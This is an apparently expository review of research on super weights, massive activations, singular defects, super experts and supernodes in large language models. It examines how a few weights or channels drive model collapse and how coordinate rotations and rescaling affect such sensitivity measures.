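*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* found sets of 3 to 45 critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Most of these neurons are single outputs of a down matrix, so disabling one is equivalent to deleting one row in one layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, disabling all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 18 to about 1.6 million, but disabling any three never raised it above 25. If such rows belong to the same dimension in different layers, removing that dimension from every layer at once, as the Fudan teams did, would reveal a dependence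 that deleting a single row would miss.

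## Can single weights explain the sensitive rows and columns?

Llama-2-13B collapsed when Zhang and colleagues scrambled everything it adds to dimension 4743, but a single weight in that row could have caused the collapse. Yu and colleagues call a weight with this effect a super weight. Their account of how it works suggests how one weight in one matrix could make rows and columns look sensitive throughout the model.

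### How one weight reaches every layer

The listed super weights are all in down matrices, mostly in early layers. In Llama-7B, the gate and up matrices of the third layer produce an unusually large value in channel 7003. The down matrix multiplies this value by an unusually large weight in the sum that gives output 3968. For example, if the value is 500 and the weight is 2, their product is 1,000. If the other 11,007 products in the sum are about 0.002 each, together they come to at most about 22.

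The layer adds this output to the residual stream, where it becomes a massive activation. Its size and position then hardly change through most of the model. Deleting the super weight shrank the activation by 75%, so the weight is the main cause but not the only one.

In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533 first appear after the second layer, on the first token of a text and usually also on the first full stop or line break. Over 100 texts, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports average values of 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of only 141 and 83. A typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.2.

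Normalization then shrinks the ordinary entries almost to zero, as in the 13B model. In one measured case, dividing by the root mean square reduces the two largest entries from magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547 to 55 and 33, and a typical entry to 0.004. The attention block therefore receives almost the same input for this token whatever the text contains.

Later tokens then attend mostly to that token. Its value vectors are nearly constant, so they act like a fixed term added to the attention output. In this way, a super weight in one row of one down matrix can cause a column of the query, key and value matrices in most later layers to receive extreme inputs.

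### What the model loses without it

Across seven tests, deleting the super weight cut Llama-7B's average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%, while deleting 7,000 of the largest other weights cut it to 69.2%. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211 without the super weight and to 6.08 without the 7,000 others.

Removing the super weight makes the model assign more probability to common function words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold.

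Yu and colleagues then deleted the weight but manually restored the massive activation. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so they conclude that the activation explains only part of the weight's effect.

The 42% may be too high. On two of the seven tests, the published score after restoration matches the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, restoration recovered 31% of the drop in score. It lowered perplexity only from 1,211 to 721, which reverses about 10% of the damage when measured as average loss per token.

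A super weight affects its layer's output only through its own row. Deleting the weight in row 3968 and column 7003 therefore changes only output dimension 3968, and restoring that dimension for every token would restore the model exactly. The unrecovered damage must come from this dimension's values on other tokens, unless the restored value was itself inaccurate.

### What the coordinates have in common

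Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, used the same search on three more models. The table combines the coordinates they found with those from Yu and colleagues, and includes only models with more than one super weight. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Model | Layers | Rows (dimensions) | Columns (channels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2231 | 2278, 6939 |
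| Llama-30B | 3, 3, 10 | 5633 | 12817, 17439, 14386 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 |
| OLMo-7B | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 269 | 7467, 8275, 453, 2300 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2, 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808, 2723 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 400, 698, 1159, 2029 | 1417 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 | 1415, 2533 | 7890 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1, 2, 3 | 940 | 711, 59, 423 |

In each of five of these models, all the super weights are in the same row. Phi-3-mini's six super weights are in three rows and two columns. Channel 808 of layer 2 and channel 2723 of layer 4 each write to the same three dimensions. In Llama-3.2-1B and in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the super weights share a column.

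The search used to find these weights makes shared rows likely. It looks for the largest spike in a down matrix's output, finds the matching spike in the input and takes the weight where they cross. It then deletes that weight and repeats the process until the large activations have mostly gone. If several weights build up one massive activation, the search will find them one after another, all in the same row. The chance of four weights all sharing one of OLMo-7B's 4,096 rows would be about 1 in 69 billion if they fell at random, but the search doesn't pick weights at random. It also examines only down matrices, so it can't show that other matrices lack such weights.

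The table is therefore poor evidence about the distribution of sensitive weights in general. But it does show that channels in different layers, up to 23 layers apart in OLMo-7B, contribute to the same dimension.

Yu and colleagues list only one super weight for Llama-2-7B, in row 2533 and column 7890, although the model has massive activations in two dimensions. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image and text model derived from Llama-2-7B, has a second super weight in row 1415 of the same column. So one channel probably produces both massive activations in Llama-2-7B too.

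### A direction instead of a weight

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, describe the same event in terms of the token's whole vector rather than any single weight. This vector is extremely long when it contains massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, these long vectors all point in almost the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them.

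To find the cause, they approximated each feed-forward block by a single matrix F. Any matrix has an input direction v that it stretches most, and it turns that input into an output direction u. These are its leading right and left singular vectors. If the stretch σ is much larger than in other directions, then

$$Fx \approx \sigma\,(v^\top x)\,u.$$

An input with a sizeable component along v produces a very long vector along u, whatever else the input contains. In the second layer of Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block increased the average length of first-token vectors from 3.5 to 932. These vectors had a component of about 1.5 along v, and the component was usually much smaller when the same tokens came second.

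A similar approximation of the whole second layer predicted the direction of the long vectors to within about 6 degrees. The second-to-last layer then removes them by adding nearly the opposite vector. When Wang and colleagues removed the component along v before the second feed-forward block, the long vectors disappeared, but the model produced random text.

Super weights and singular defects are consistent with each other if one channel dominates the block. The block's output is then approximately that channel's value multiplied by the corresponding column of the down matrix, so u should point along that column. A super weight would be one of the column's largest entries, and v would describe the inputs that activate the channel. Comparing column 7890 of the down matrix in Llama-2-7B with the observed direction would test this, but neither team reports doing so.

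The direction involves more than one weight. A vector whose only large entries are 2,622 and 1,547 lies about 31 degrees from the nearest coordinate axis. The super weight in row 2533 can produce only one of these entries, while the whole column can produce both.

The singular-defect account also helps explain why only certain tokens are affected. When Wang and colleagues removed all the attention blocks from Llama-2-7B and entered each vocabulary token separately, full stops and line breaks still became long vectors. Most other tokens become long vectors only in the first position of the input, and only with the attention blocks in place.

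The two 2024 studies and this one report conflicting results for Mistral-7B. Wang and colleagues found no long vectors among the initial tokens of their test sentence, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports massive activations on its first token. Different test inputs might explain the conflict, since adding a start marker to the text moves some of the massive activations in the related Mixtral model.

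### Super experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer a further test. In these models, a component called a router chooses the experts that process each token. Su and colleagues searched the layers where massive activations form for experts whose down matrices produced extreme outputs. They call these experts "super experts".

Qwen3-30B-A3B has three such experts among its 6,144, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while the next-highest expert output was 63.5. Skipping all three whenever the router chose them raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86 and cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 88% to 1.4%. Skipping three random experts from the same layers left perplexity at 8.72 and accuracy at 88%.

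Ten of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts are super experts. Removing them cut its accuracy on the same problems from 97.6% to 4%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so it can greatly understate the damage.

An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million weights, so skipping a whole expert doesn't show which of its weights matter. Su and colleagues therefore also deleted a single weight, in row 940, from each of the three super experts. The model then repeated itself instead of solving a simple equation, which it could still solve after random deletions. Su and colleagues give sample answers for this test rather than accuracy scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

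The experts seem to build the massive activation in stages. The router strongly favours them for the first token, and each adds to dimension 940 in turn. Removing them reduced attention to the first token by about 90% in most layers. Large outputs alone don't have this effect. Some experts in the last layer also produced extreme values, but skipping three of them left perplexity at 8.71.

### The 2026 pruning replication

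In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues reported deleting weights from ten models. They used coordinates that they attribute to Yu and colleagues for five of the models, and chose the two largest weights for the rest.

| Model | How chosen | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | known coordinates | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | known coordinates | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
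| Phi-3-mini | known coordinates | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | known coordinates | 1 | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | known coordinates | 3 | 7.44 | infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | magnitude | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | magnitude | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | magnitude | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | magnitude | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | magnitude | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 |

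The first five results strongly confirm that a few weights can be indispensable. The source of the Llama-3-8B coordinates is unclear, because the list that Yu and colleagues published in 2024 has no entry for that model. The paper also describes the OLMo weights in one place as chosen by magnitude and in another as taken from the published list.

Its abstract concludes that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models. The other five results can't establish this, since they show only that the two largest weights weren't critical. In Llama-7B, deleting thousands of large weights did little harm, even though some were larger than the super weight. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that ranking weights by magnitude may miss critical ones that a search for activation spikes would find.

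Llama-3.2-1B provides direct evidence that this happened. Su and colleagues found four super weights in it by searching for spikes, and the model wrote gibberish without them. Deleting only two weights might have had little effect even if both were super weights. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* found four critical neurons in this model, which collapsed only after losing all four. These neurons may be the four rows that contain the super weights, which would explain why both studies found four.

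The evidence for three of the other models is indirect. Owen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B collapses when its massive activations are set to zero. Llama-3.1-8B was trained further from Llama-3-8B, which collapsed without three weights. Wang and colleagues found that the long vectors in these two models point in similar directions. Zeroing the weights at the same three coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B would be an easy test. Qwen2.5-1.5B also has long vectors that share one direction, but this doesn't show that a few weights create them.

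Gemma-2-9B could be a real exception. Owen and colleagues found that a later Gemma model depends little on its massive activations, so a weight that creates them in Gemma-2-9B might not matter much either.

The original search used only one prompt, so Subramanian and colleagues also ran 1,000 samples of WikiText-2 through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so in every sample. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a weight that consistently produces a spike is not necessarily indispensable.

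### A match with the mutagenesis screen

Super weights and massive activations could also explain the most vulnerable columns in the screen by Hu and colleagues. Each column on their maps of the value matrices covers 64 dimensions, so dividing a dimension's number by 64 and dropping the remainder gives its column.

| Dimension | Model | Divided by 64 | Column | Found sensitive in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
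| 1415 | Llama-2-7B | 22.1 | 22 | Llama-2-7B |
| 1512 | Llama-2-7B | 23.6 | 23 | Llama-2-7B, layer 1 |
| 2533 | Llama-2-7B | 39.6 | 39 | Llama-2-7B |
| 2070 | Mistral-7B | 32.3 | 32 | Zephyr |

Dimensions 1415, 2533 and 2070 have massive activations. Dimensions 2533 and 2070 also contain the super weights that Yu and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, respectively. Nobody seems to have located the super weight of Zephyr, which was trained from Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B's stayed in place in another chat model trained from it.

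The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The screen flags three of 64 columns in Llama-2-7B and one of 64 in Zephyr. If the flagged columns were unrelated to super weights, the chance that 2533 and 2070 would both fall in one would be 3/64 × 1/64, or about 1 in 1,400. Requiring 1415 to fall in another flagged column reduces the chance to about 1 in 43,000.

These odds hold only if no other columns stood out. Hu and colleagues picked their examples from maps rather than by a statistical rule, so others may have stood out too. If ten columns had stood out in each model, the chance of all three matches would still be about 1 in 290.

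Attention explains why the value matrices would be so vulnerable in column 39. Setting a block in this column to the matrix's maximum multiplies the massive activation by weights far larger than the learned ones. This changes the first token's value vector, which attention then copies into nearly every later token. Large negative weights would do similar damage, which fits the finding that setting blocks in this column to either the maximum or the minimum had effects. Zeroing the weights would matter much less, because the original value vector is small.

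The explanation doesn't work for layer 0. Column 39 was already sensitive there, but the super weight is in the down matrix of layer 1, so the massive activations don't exist until layer 1 has finished. Something else must make column 39 sensitive in layer 0.

Timing may also explain column 23. Although it looks like a misprint for column 22, Hu and colleagues name it only for layer 1, whose attention block runs before the super weight has acted. Column 23 could reflect a different kind of outlier, because Zhang and colleagues treat dimension 1512, which lies there, as an outlier, while *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* lists no dimension in that column.

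Even in later layers, the match isn't enough to identify which of a column's 64 dimensions is responsible. It also doesn't show that the super weight is the cause, because the screen altered the matrices that read the massive activation rather than the weight that creates it.

The screen's unused results could provide a better test. Hu and colleagues also zeroed every block, including the one at row 39 and column 123 of Llama-2-7B's layer 1 down matrix, which contains the super weight. Zephyr's equivalent block is at row 32 and column 114. Zeroing a block rarely changed the text at all, so severe damage from zeroing either of these two would be strong evidence for the single-weight explanation.

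### Columns that super weights do not explain

Models also have ordinary outlier dimensions, whose values are large on many tokens rather than extreme on one or two. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* counted 10 such dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, using a threshold of 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of the layers. None of them has massive activations.

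Ordinary outliers are a more likely cause of the column stripes on maps based on output error, such as those of Llama-65B. These maps average the squared input over all tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a normalized value of 55 on one token adds 55²/2,048, about 1.5, to the average for its column. The average over all dimensions is 1, so this alone would hardly make the column stand out. A value of 6 on every token, by contrast, would contribute 36.

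A measure that includes the output gradient could rank the same columns differently, because many later tokens depend on the token with the massive activation. That dependence may also explain why these columns are so prominent in the screen, which measures changes in the model's final text.

Rows and columns without massive activations can matter too, as Zhang and colleagues found when they spared those two dimensions in Llama-2-13B.

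## Do a few feed-forward channels carry most of the loss?

In Llama-3.1-8B, a super weight would be one of 12,288 weights in its feed-forward channel. Cherilyn and Safaai studied whole channels. They estimated how much removing each feed-forward channel in several models would raise the loss, and they call the 1% of channels with the highest estimates in each layer supernodes.

### How the score works

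Let $u_i$ be the number that channel i produces for a token, and $v_i$ its column of the down matrix. Removing the channel changes the block's output by

$$\Delta y = -u_i v_i.$$

Let g be the gradient of the token's loss with respect to the block's output. The slope of the loss along the channel's write direction is then $s_i = v_i^\top g$. With squared gradients standing in for the curvature, as they do for single weights, the estimated rise in the loss is

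$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[u_i^2\,(v_i^\top g)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(u_i s_i)^2\right].$$

If a channel has u = 3 and s = 0.1 on half of the tokens and is inactive on the rest, its score is ½ × ½ × 0.3², or 0.0225. A forward and a backward pass give u and s for all channels at once. Cherilyn and Safaai averaged over 64 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each.

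If we double a channel's up row and halve its down column, $u_i$ doubles and $s_i$ halves, so this score stays the same. This rescaling does distort the squared gradients of single weights.

The product $u_i s_i$ also equals the sum of each weight times its gradient over the channel's column in the down matrix. The same sum over the channel's row in the up matrix gives the same total, because $u_i$ is proportional to that row. A high-scoring channel must therefore have sensitive weights, by the first-order measure, in both its up row and its down column. The total doesn't show whether the sensitivity is spread over thousands of weights or comes from one.

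The formula omits the first-order term, the average of $-u_i s_i$, which should be small after training. Like the estimates for single weights, it is unreliable for a change as large as removal, so Cherilyn and Safaai checked it by removing channels one at a time. Removing the channels with the highest scores did more damage on average, and the score found damaging channels more often than activation size did. But the effects of single channels were sparse and noisy, so the score identifies the top few percent more reliably than it ranks the rest.

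### How concentrated the score is

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 channels per layer, so each layer has 143 supernodes. In the median layer, they account for 58.7% of the total score, compared with 1% if all channels scored the same. The share is highest in the early and late layers.

| Model | Top 1% of channels, median layer | Range over layers | Highest score ÷ layer average | Share of the single top channel |
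|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 31.3–97.8% | 1,242 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 33.0–86.1% | 2,657 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1% | 45.1–98.9% | 2,242 | 16% |
| Qwen2-7B | 68.1% | 42.0–99.7% | 2,814 | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 71.7% | 33.3–94.1% | 3,690 | 34% |

The last column is the ratio beside it divided by the number of channels in a layer. One channel typically accounts for between a tenth and a third of its layer's score, so the channels that meet the 1% threshold do not all have similar scores.

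Squaring makes the concentration look more extreme. For 1% of channels to hold 58.7% of a squared score, their typical value of $u_i s_i$ has to be about 12 times that of the others, which is still a large difference.

Each score estimates the harm from removing one channel while keeping all the others. The harm from removing many together can be much larger or smaller than the sum of their scores, so the shares can't be read as portions of the model's loss. The ranking still has support from direct removal, because a pruning procedure that started with the supernodes ruined Llama-3.1-8B.

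All of these models have a single feed-forward block per layer. Cherilyn and Safaai did not test attention blocks or mixtures of experts. Su and colleagues found super experts, which shows that importance can be very uneven between experts, but they did not show how importance is divided among the channels within an expert.

### Large activations explain only part of it

Few of the channels with the largest activations are also among those with the highest scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% by activation and the top 1% by score each contain 143 channels, and they share about 15. This is an overlap of 5.4%, counting shared channels as a percentage of all channels in either set. In Llama-3.1-70B, the overlap is 8.4%.

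The length of a channel's weight vectors predicts its score even worse than its activation size does. Over all the channels in a layer, the rank correlation with score is 0.32 for activation size, 0.15 for the length of the gate row, and about zero for the lengths of the up row and the down column.

Cherilyn and Safaai then recalculated the concentration, leaving out parts of the score. The table gives the share held by the top 1% of channels. Its percentages can be compared with each other but not with the medians above, because the table combines layers differently.

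| Score used | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients only, E[s²] | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Activations only, E[u²] | 27.0% | 21.1% |
| Product of the two averages, E[u²] E[s²] | 38.3% | 32.1% |
| Exact score, E[u²s²] | 40.2% | 61.4% |

The third line would equal the fourth if the sizes of a channel's activations and gradients were unrelated. This is K-FAC's independence assumption, applied to the down matrix. In the 70B model, the assumption accounts for only slightly more than half of the concentration.

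Multiplying a channel's average u² by its average s² can understate its importance. Suppose one channel has u² = 1 and s² = 1 on every token, while another has u² = 100 and s² = 100 on one token in 100, and both are 0 on the rest. Both averages are 1 for each channel, so the product gives the channels the same score. The second channel's exact score is 100 times as high, because its large activations occur exactly when the loss is sensitive to them.

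The close match in the 8B model is weaker evidence for independence than it seems. If the relation between activations and gradients doubled every channel's score, the top 1% would still hold the same share. The two versions could also select different channels and still give similar percentages. Only one large model was tested, so it is also unclear whether size causes the assumption to fail.

### Are supernodes constants?

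Replacing massive activations with their averages hardly harmed most models, which showed that these activations act as constants. Cherilyn and Safaai found that doing the same to supernode activations caused severe damage, while doing it to random channels had a negligible effect. This suggests that supernodes carry information that varies from token to token.

Replacing a channel's values with their average does not rule out a constant that appears on only one token. A channel that produces 500 on the first token of a 512-token passage and 0 elsewhere has an average of about 1, so the replacement would remove the spike and whatever depends on it. The massive-activation test avoided this by using the average at the place where the activation occurs. Cherilyn and Safaai leave open whether supernodes are tied to particular token positions or to the tokens that attract most of the attention.

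### Growth during training

OLMo-2-7B's developers published many intermediate versions of the model, so Cherilyn and Safaai could follow the score through training. They measured it on the same Wikipedia passages for ten versions, which had been trained on between about 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens.

The median share of the top 1% rose from 18.6% to 71.7%, with some reversals along the way. The typical $u_i s_i$ of the top channels rose from about 5 times that of the rest to about 16 times, and the highest score rose from 77 times the layer's average to 3,690 times. Since the architecture and the text stayed the same, the concentration must come mostly from training. Why training has this effect is unknown. The earliest version had already learned from a billion tokens, so the 18.6% is not the share in an untrained model.

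The set of top channels settled much later than the concentration of loss did. The top 1% of channels in the earliest version overlapped with the final model's by 0.5%, the amount expected by chance. Even in the last version before the final one, the overlap was only 20.8%, or about 38 of 110 channels per layer. A channel's starting weights therefore don't seem to determine whether it becomes a supernode.

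### Different texts pick out different channels

The concentration appeared on Wikipedia articles, general web text, code and scientific papers, but the highest-scoring channels mostly differed between them. The top 1% of channels for any two kinds of text overlapped by about 6% on average. For two sets of 143 channels, that means about 16 in common, compared with one or two by chance.

Narrowing the definition to the top 0.1% of channels, about 14 per layer, did not make the selection more stable. The overlap was 4.6%, or about one shared channel.

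Part of the disagreement may be noise. Rare coincidences between activations and gradients can dominate a score, and 32,768 tokens may contain too few of them for a stable estimate. Pruning based on the scores also kept improving as Cherilyn and Safaai used more passages. Comparing two samples of the same kind of text, as Cui and Wang did for individual weights, would separate noise from real differences between domains.

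Cui and Wang found far higher overlaps, probably because they used squared gradients, which tend to be large where inputs are large. The channels with large activations are fairly stable across domains. The top 1% of channels by activation overlapped between domains 3.7 times as much as the supernodes did. Which channels count as supernodes therefore depends on the text as well as the model, so an engineer who wants to protect them has to identify them using text that resembles the model's intended use.

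### Halos

Channels in the same layer can write to the same dimensions of the residual stream, though they don't feed into each other. Cherilyn and Safaai looked for groups of channels that share dimensions with the supernodes. For each dimension, they added up the absolute values in the supernodes' down columns, then took the 256 dimensions with the largest totals, about 6% of the stream.

The "write halo" is the 10% of the layer's other channels whose down columns are most concentrated on these dimensions. The "read halo" is the 10% of the next layer's channels whose gate and up rows are most concentrated there. If halos are real functional groups, a few important columns of one down matrix would be linked, through 256 of its rows, to particular columns of the next layer's gate and up matrices.

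The evidence for the write halo is weak. The values of $u_i s_i$ for its channels were more strongly correlated with those of the supernodes, with a redundancy score about twice that of comparable channels. But channels that write to the same dimensions receive the same gradients there, so some of this correlation follows from the halo's definition. Removing halo channels also did slightly more harm than removing other channels with similar scores, when it should have done less if they merely duplicated what the supernodes do.

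For the read halo, Cherilyn and Safaai set the 256 dimensions to zero at the input of the next feed-forward block. The halo channels' values changed 1.94 times as much as those of the comparison channels, and 2.8 times as much in late layers. This effect is larger but less surprising, because the halo consists of the channels that rely most on those inputs. The dimensions also carry what earlier blocks wrote, so setting them to zero removes more than the supernodes' output.

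Choosing the supernodes by activation size instead gave nearly the same result, although the two sets share few channels. The pattern may therefore be a property of a set of heavily used dimensions rather than of the supernodes. A more direct test would remove only the supernodes' contribution to the stream and measure how the next layer responds.

### Other searches for critical neurons

*FFSplit* (2024), an early study, ranked hidden units by the size of their output. Removing the top 3% in each layer cut accuracy far more than removing the bottom 3%. This comparison shows that importance is uneven, but not how steeply it falls between the two extremes.

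In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for important units in attention as well as feed-forward matrices. They ran four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and several languages, kept the units that were among the most active on all four, and disabled more and more of them until the model failed. They call the units disabled by that point keystone neurons. Disabling 90 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.0072% of all units, reduced its scores to zero on all four benchmarks, while disabling 90 random units barely changed the scores.

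A score of zero can overstate the damage. Qwen3-8B also scored zero without its 126 keystone neurons, even on a multiple-choice test where guessing would earn about 25%, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. The model evidently stopped giving usable answers but kept most of its ability to predict text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct largely lost that ability, as its perplexity rose from 11.8 to 522.

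Keystone neurons are far more stable than supernodes. Across five separate groups of prompts, the sets overlapped by 74% to 97%, depending on the model. This is compatible with the 6% for supernodes, because Ji and colleagues' method favours stability. They chose units by activation, kept only those active on every prompt, and had each group of prompts cover the same four subjects.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports even greater consistency, finding the same critical neurons for any text longer than ten tokens in any of five languages. But it ranks neurons by how much their activations change when strong random noise is added to the input, so the ranking may depend more on the noise than on the text.

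The two studies differ on how exact the critical values have to be. Ji and colleagues found that modestly scaling the keystone neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, up or down, sharply lowered scores on the benchmarks. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, halving the output of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Multiplying the output by 0.3 raised perplexity to 2,194, and setting it to zero raised perplexity to 3.9 million. Reversing the sign at full size gave a perplexity of 26, so the size of these outputs matters much more than their direction. That would fit a role in normalization, which depends on squared values. The studies used different models and scaled different numbers of units, 1,077 versus seven, so they may both be right.

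The critical neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* are mostly rows of down matrices, whereas a supernode is a column. The study also disabled units of the gate and up matrices, which silences whole channels. In Llama-3.2-1B, disabling the ten top-ranked units raised perplexity from 18 to 74, and disabling 1,000 raised it to 307. Both increases were far smaller than the one from disabling the four critical neurons.

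This is hard to reconcile with that model's four super weights, since silencing channel 1417 removes all of them. Either the noise-based ranking missed the channel, or the four critical rows also receive essential input from other channels. Silencing channel 1417 alone would show which explanation is right.

Disabling about 1% of the units does moderate damage when they are selected in other ways. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), disabling the 1% of neurons with the highest average activation cut performance on medical questions by 20%, and disabling 5% cut it by 62.6%. This is consistent with the small overlap between active channels and supernodes. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected 5,228 of 458,752 hidden units for their relation to grammar. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2%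 of cases, compared with 3.6% for random units. The set of critical channels therefore depends on the ability tested as well as on the text.

### From a critical channel to a few of its weights

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced how channel 7890 in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B comes to matter so much. This channel's column contains the model's super weight. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector instead of an average of several. This unaveraged vector lines up with the channel's gate row, so the channel produces an enormous value that later tokens don't trigger.

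To test the explanation, Li and colleagues prevented the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token. Later tokens then attended heavily to it, as they normally do to the first token. Merely making the token's attention output longer did not have this effect.

Channel 7890 has exceptionally long gate and up rows. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations between length and score, because one channel hardly affects a correlation over thousands of channels. Most weights in the channel's down column are close to zero, but those in a few dimensions, including 2533, are large.

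Stahlberg and Kumar report a similar tendency among hidden units in general in *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*. Units whose outgoing weights differ widely in strength tend to be more critical than units with uniform ones. If this holds for supernodes, much of their sensitivity could lie in the entries where their columns cross a few rows. Deleting the largest entries of a supernode's column one at a time would show whether it does, which a score for the whole channel can't.

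## Would the pattern survive a change of coordinates or of training?

Channel 7890 of Llama-2-7B writes large values to a few dimensions of the residual stream, including 2533. A model can store exactly the same computation in other coordinates, where the channel would still exist but dimension 2533 would no longer stand out. The meaning of a sensitive row or column therefore depends on which axes the architecture fixes.

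### Which axes can change?

Feed-forward channels can be reordered without changing the model's output, but they can't be mixed, because SiLU acts on each one separately. For example, SiLU turns gate values of 2 and −2 into 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52. Adding the gate values first gives 0, which SiLU leaves unchanged.

A change of coordinates can't mix attention heads, because each head has its own attention scores. Within a head, attention only averages the value vectors, so we can multiply the head's rows of the value matrix by any invertible matrix M, and its columns of the output matrix by the inverse of M, without changing the model's output. A single coordinate inside a head therefore has no fixed meaning in these two matrices. The query and key matrices of Llama-style models allow less freedom, because the rotation that encodes word order acts on fixed pairs of coordinates.

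The residual stream has the most freedom. The only obstacle is the normalization weight γ_j, or gain, which treats each dimension differently. Multiplying column j of every matrix that reads the normalized stream by γ_j makes the gains unnecessary. After that, any rotation R of the stream leaves the model's function unchanged if the matrices turn with it:

$$W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}R^\top, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to R\,W_{\text{write}}.$$

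The rotations cancel because $R^\top R$ is the identity, and normalization still works because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The token embeddings and the final output matrix must also be rotated. Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to a trained 200-million-weight model. Its loss, about 3.02, changed by much less than the loss varies between training runs with different random seeds.

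### How a rotation hides a column

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of rotating the coordinates with a vector that has one large entry. Suppose a matrix has two inputs, 10 and 0. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives both inputs a magnitude of 7.07. The squared inputs change from 100 and 0 to 50 and 50, so the column that held all of the squared-gradient sensitivity now holds half. With 4,096 dimensions, a suitable rotation can leave each column with 1/4,096 of the sensitivity.

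Rotating the stream doesn't change the overall total or the row totals of the gate and up matrices, because the squared inputs still add up to 100. The column totals of the down matrix also stay the same. Each channel therefore keeps its total sensitivity in all three matrices, but the totals for individual dimensions can change completely.

A super weight can disappear in the same way. If the only large entry in a down column is 2, spreading it evenly over 4,096 dimensions gives entries of about 0.03. Deleting one of these entries would do little damage, although deleting the whole column would do as much as before.

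### Rescaling

Doubling a channel's up row and halving its down column also leaves the model's output unchanged. This changes the squared gradients of individual weights, but not their first-order scores or the channel's supernode score. Doubling the gate row can't be offset in the same way, because SiLU isn't linear (SiLU(2) is 1.76, while twice SiLU(1) is 1.46). This may be why Cherilyn and Safaai found a weak correlation between a channel's score and the length of its gate row, but almost none for its up row or down column.

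Removing the gains also rescales the weights, sometimes by a large factor. Qiu and colleagues found a gain of 0.006 for an outlier dimension. Folding that gain into the matrices makes the column's weights 167 times smaller and its squared gradients about 28,000 times larger. Maps of the squared gradients made before and after folding could therefore differ by that factor in that column.

| Measure | Reorder channels | Rescale a channel | Rotate the stream |
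|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a weight | moves | changes | changes |
| Squared gradient of a weight | moves | changes | changes |
| Weight × gradient | moves | same | changes |
| Supernode score | moves | same | same |
| Singular values of a matrix | same | change | same |

### Why do some dimensions stand out?

If every rotation is equally good, a large feature should normally be spread over many dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured how far real models depart from this with kurtosis, which for the entries of a token's vector is

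$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]\right)^2},$$

where μ is their mean. Entries that follow a bell curve give 3, while one huge entry among 1,000 gives about 1,000. In a model with 1,280 dimensions, 20 to 60 of them had outliers in a typical layer, and the kurtosis was far above 3. After a random rotation of the same vectors, it was almost exactly 3.

They then tested possible causes of the outliers. Replacing the separate gains with a single one didn't remove them. To test whether rounding in the computer's arithmetic was responsible, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. With one rotation shared by all blocks, the outliers appeared in the coordinates where the blocks compute, but not in the stream itself. With a different rotation for each block, the outliers almost vanished. Both models learned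 as well as the original, so good performance doesn't require outliers in individual dimensions. The layers seem to produce the outliers jointly by working in the same coordinates.

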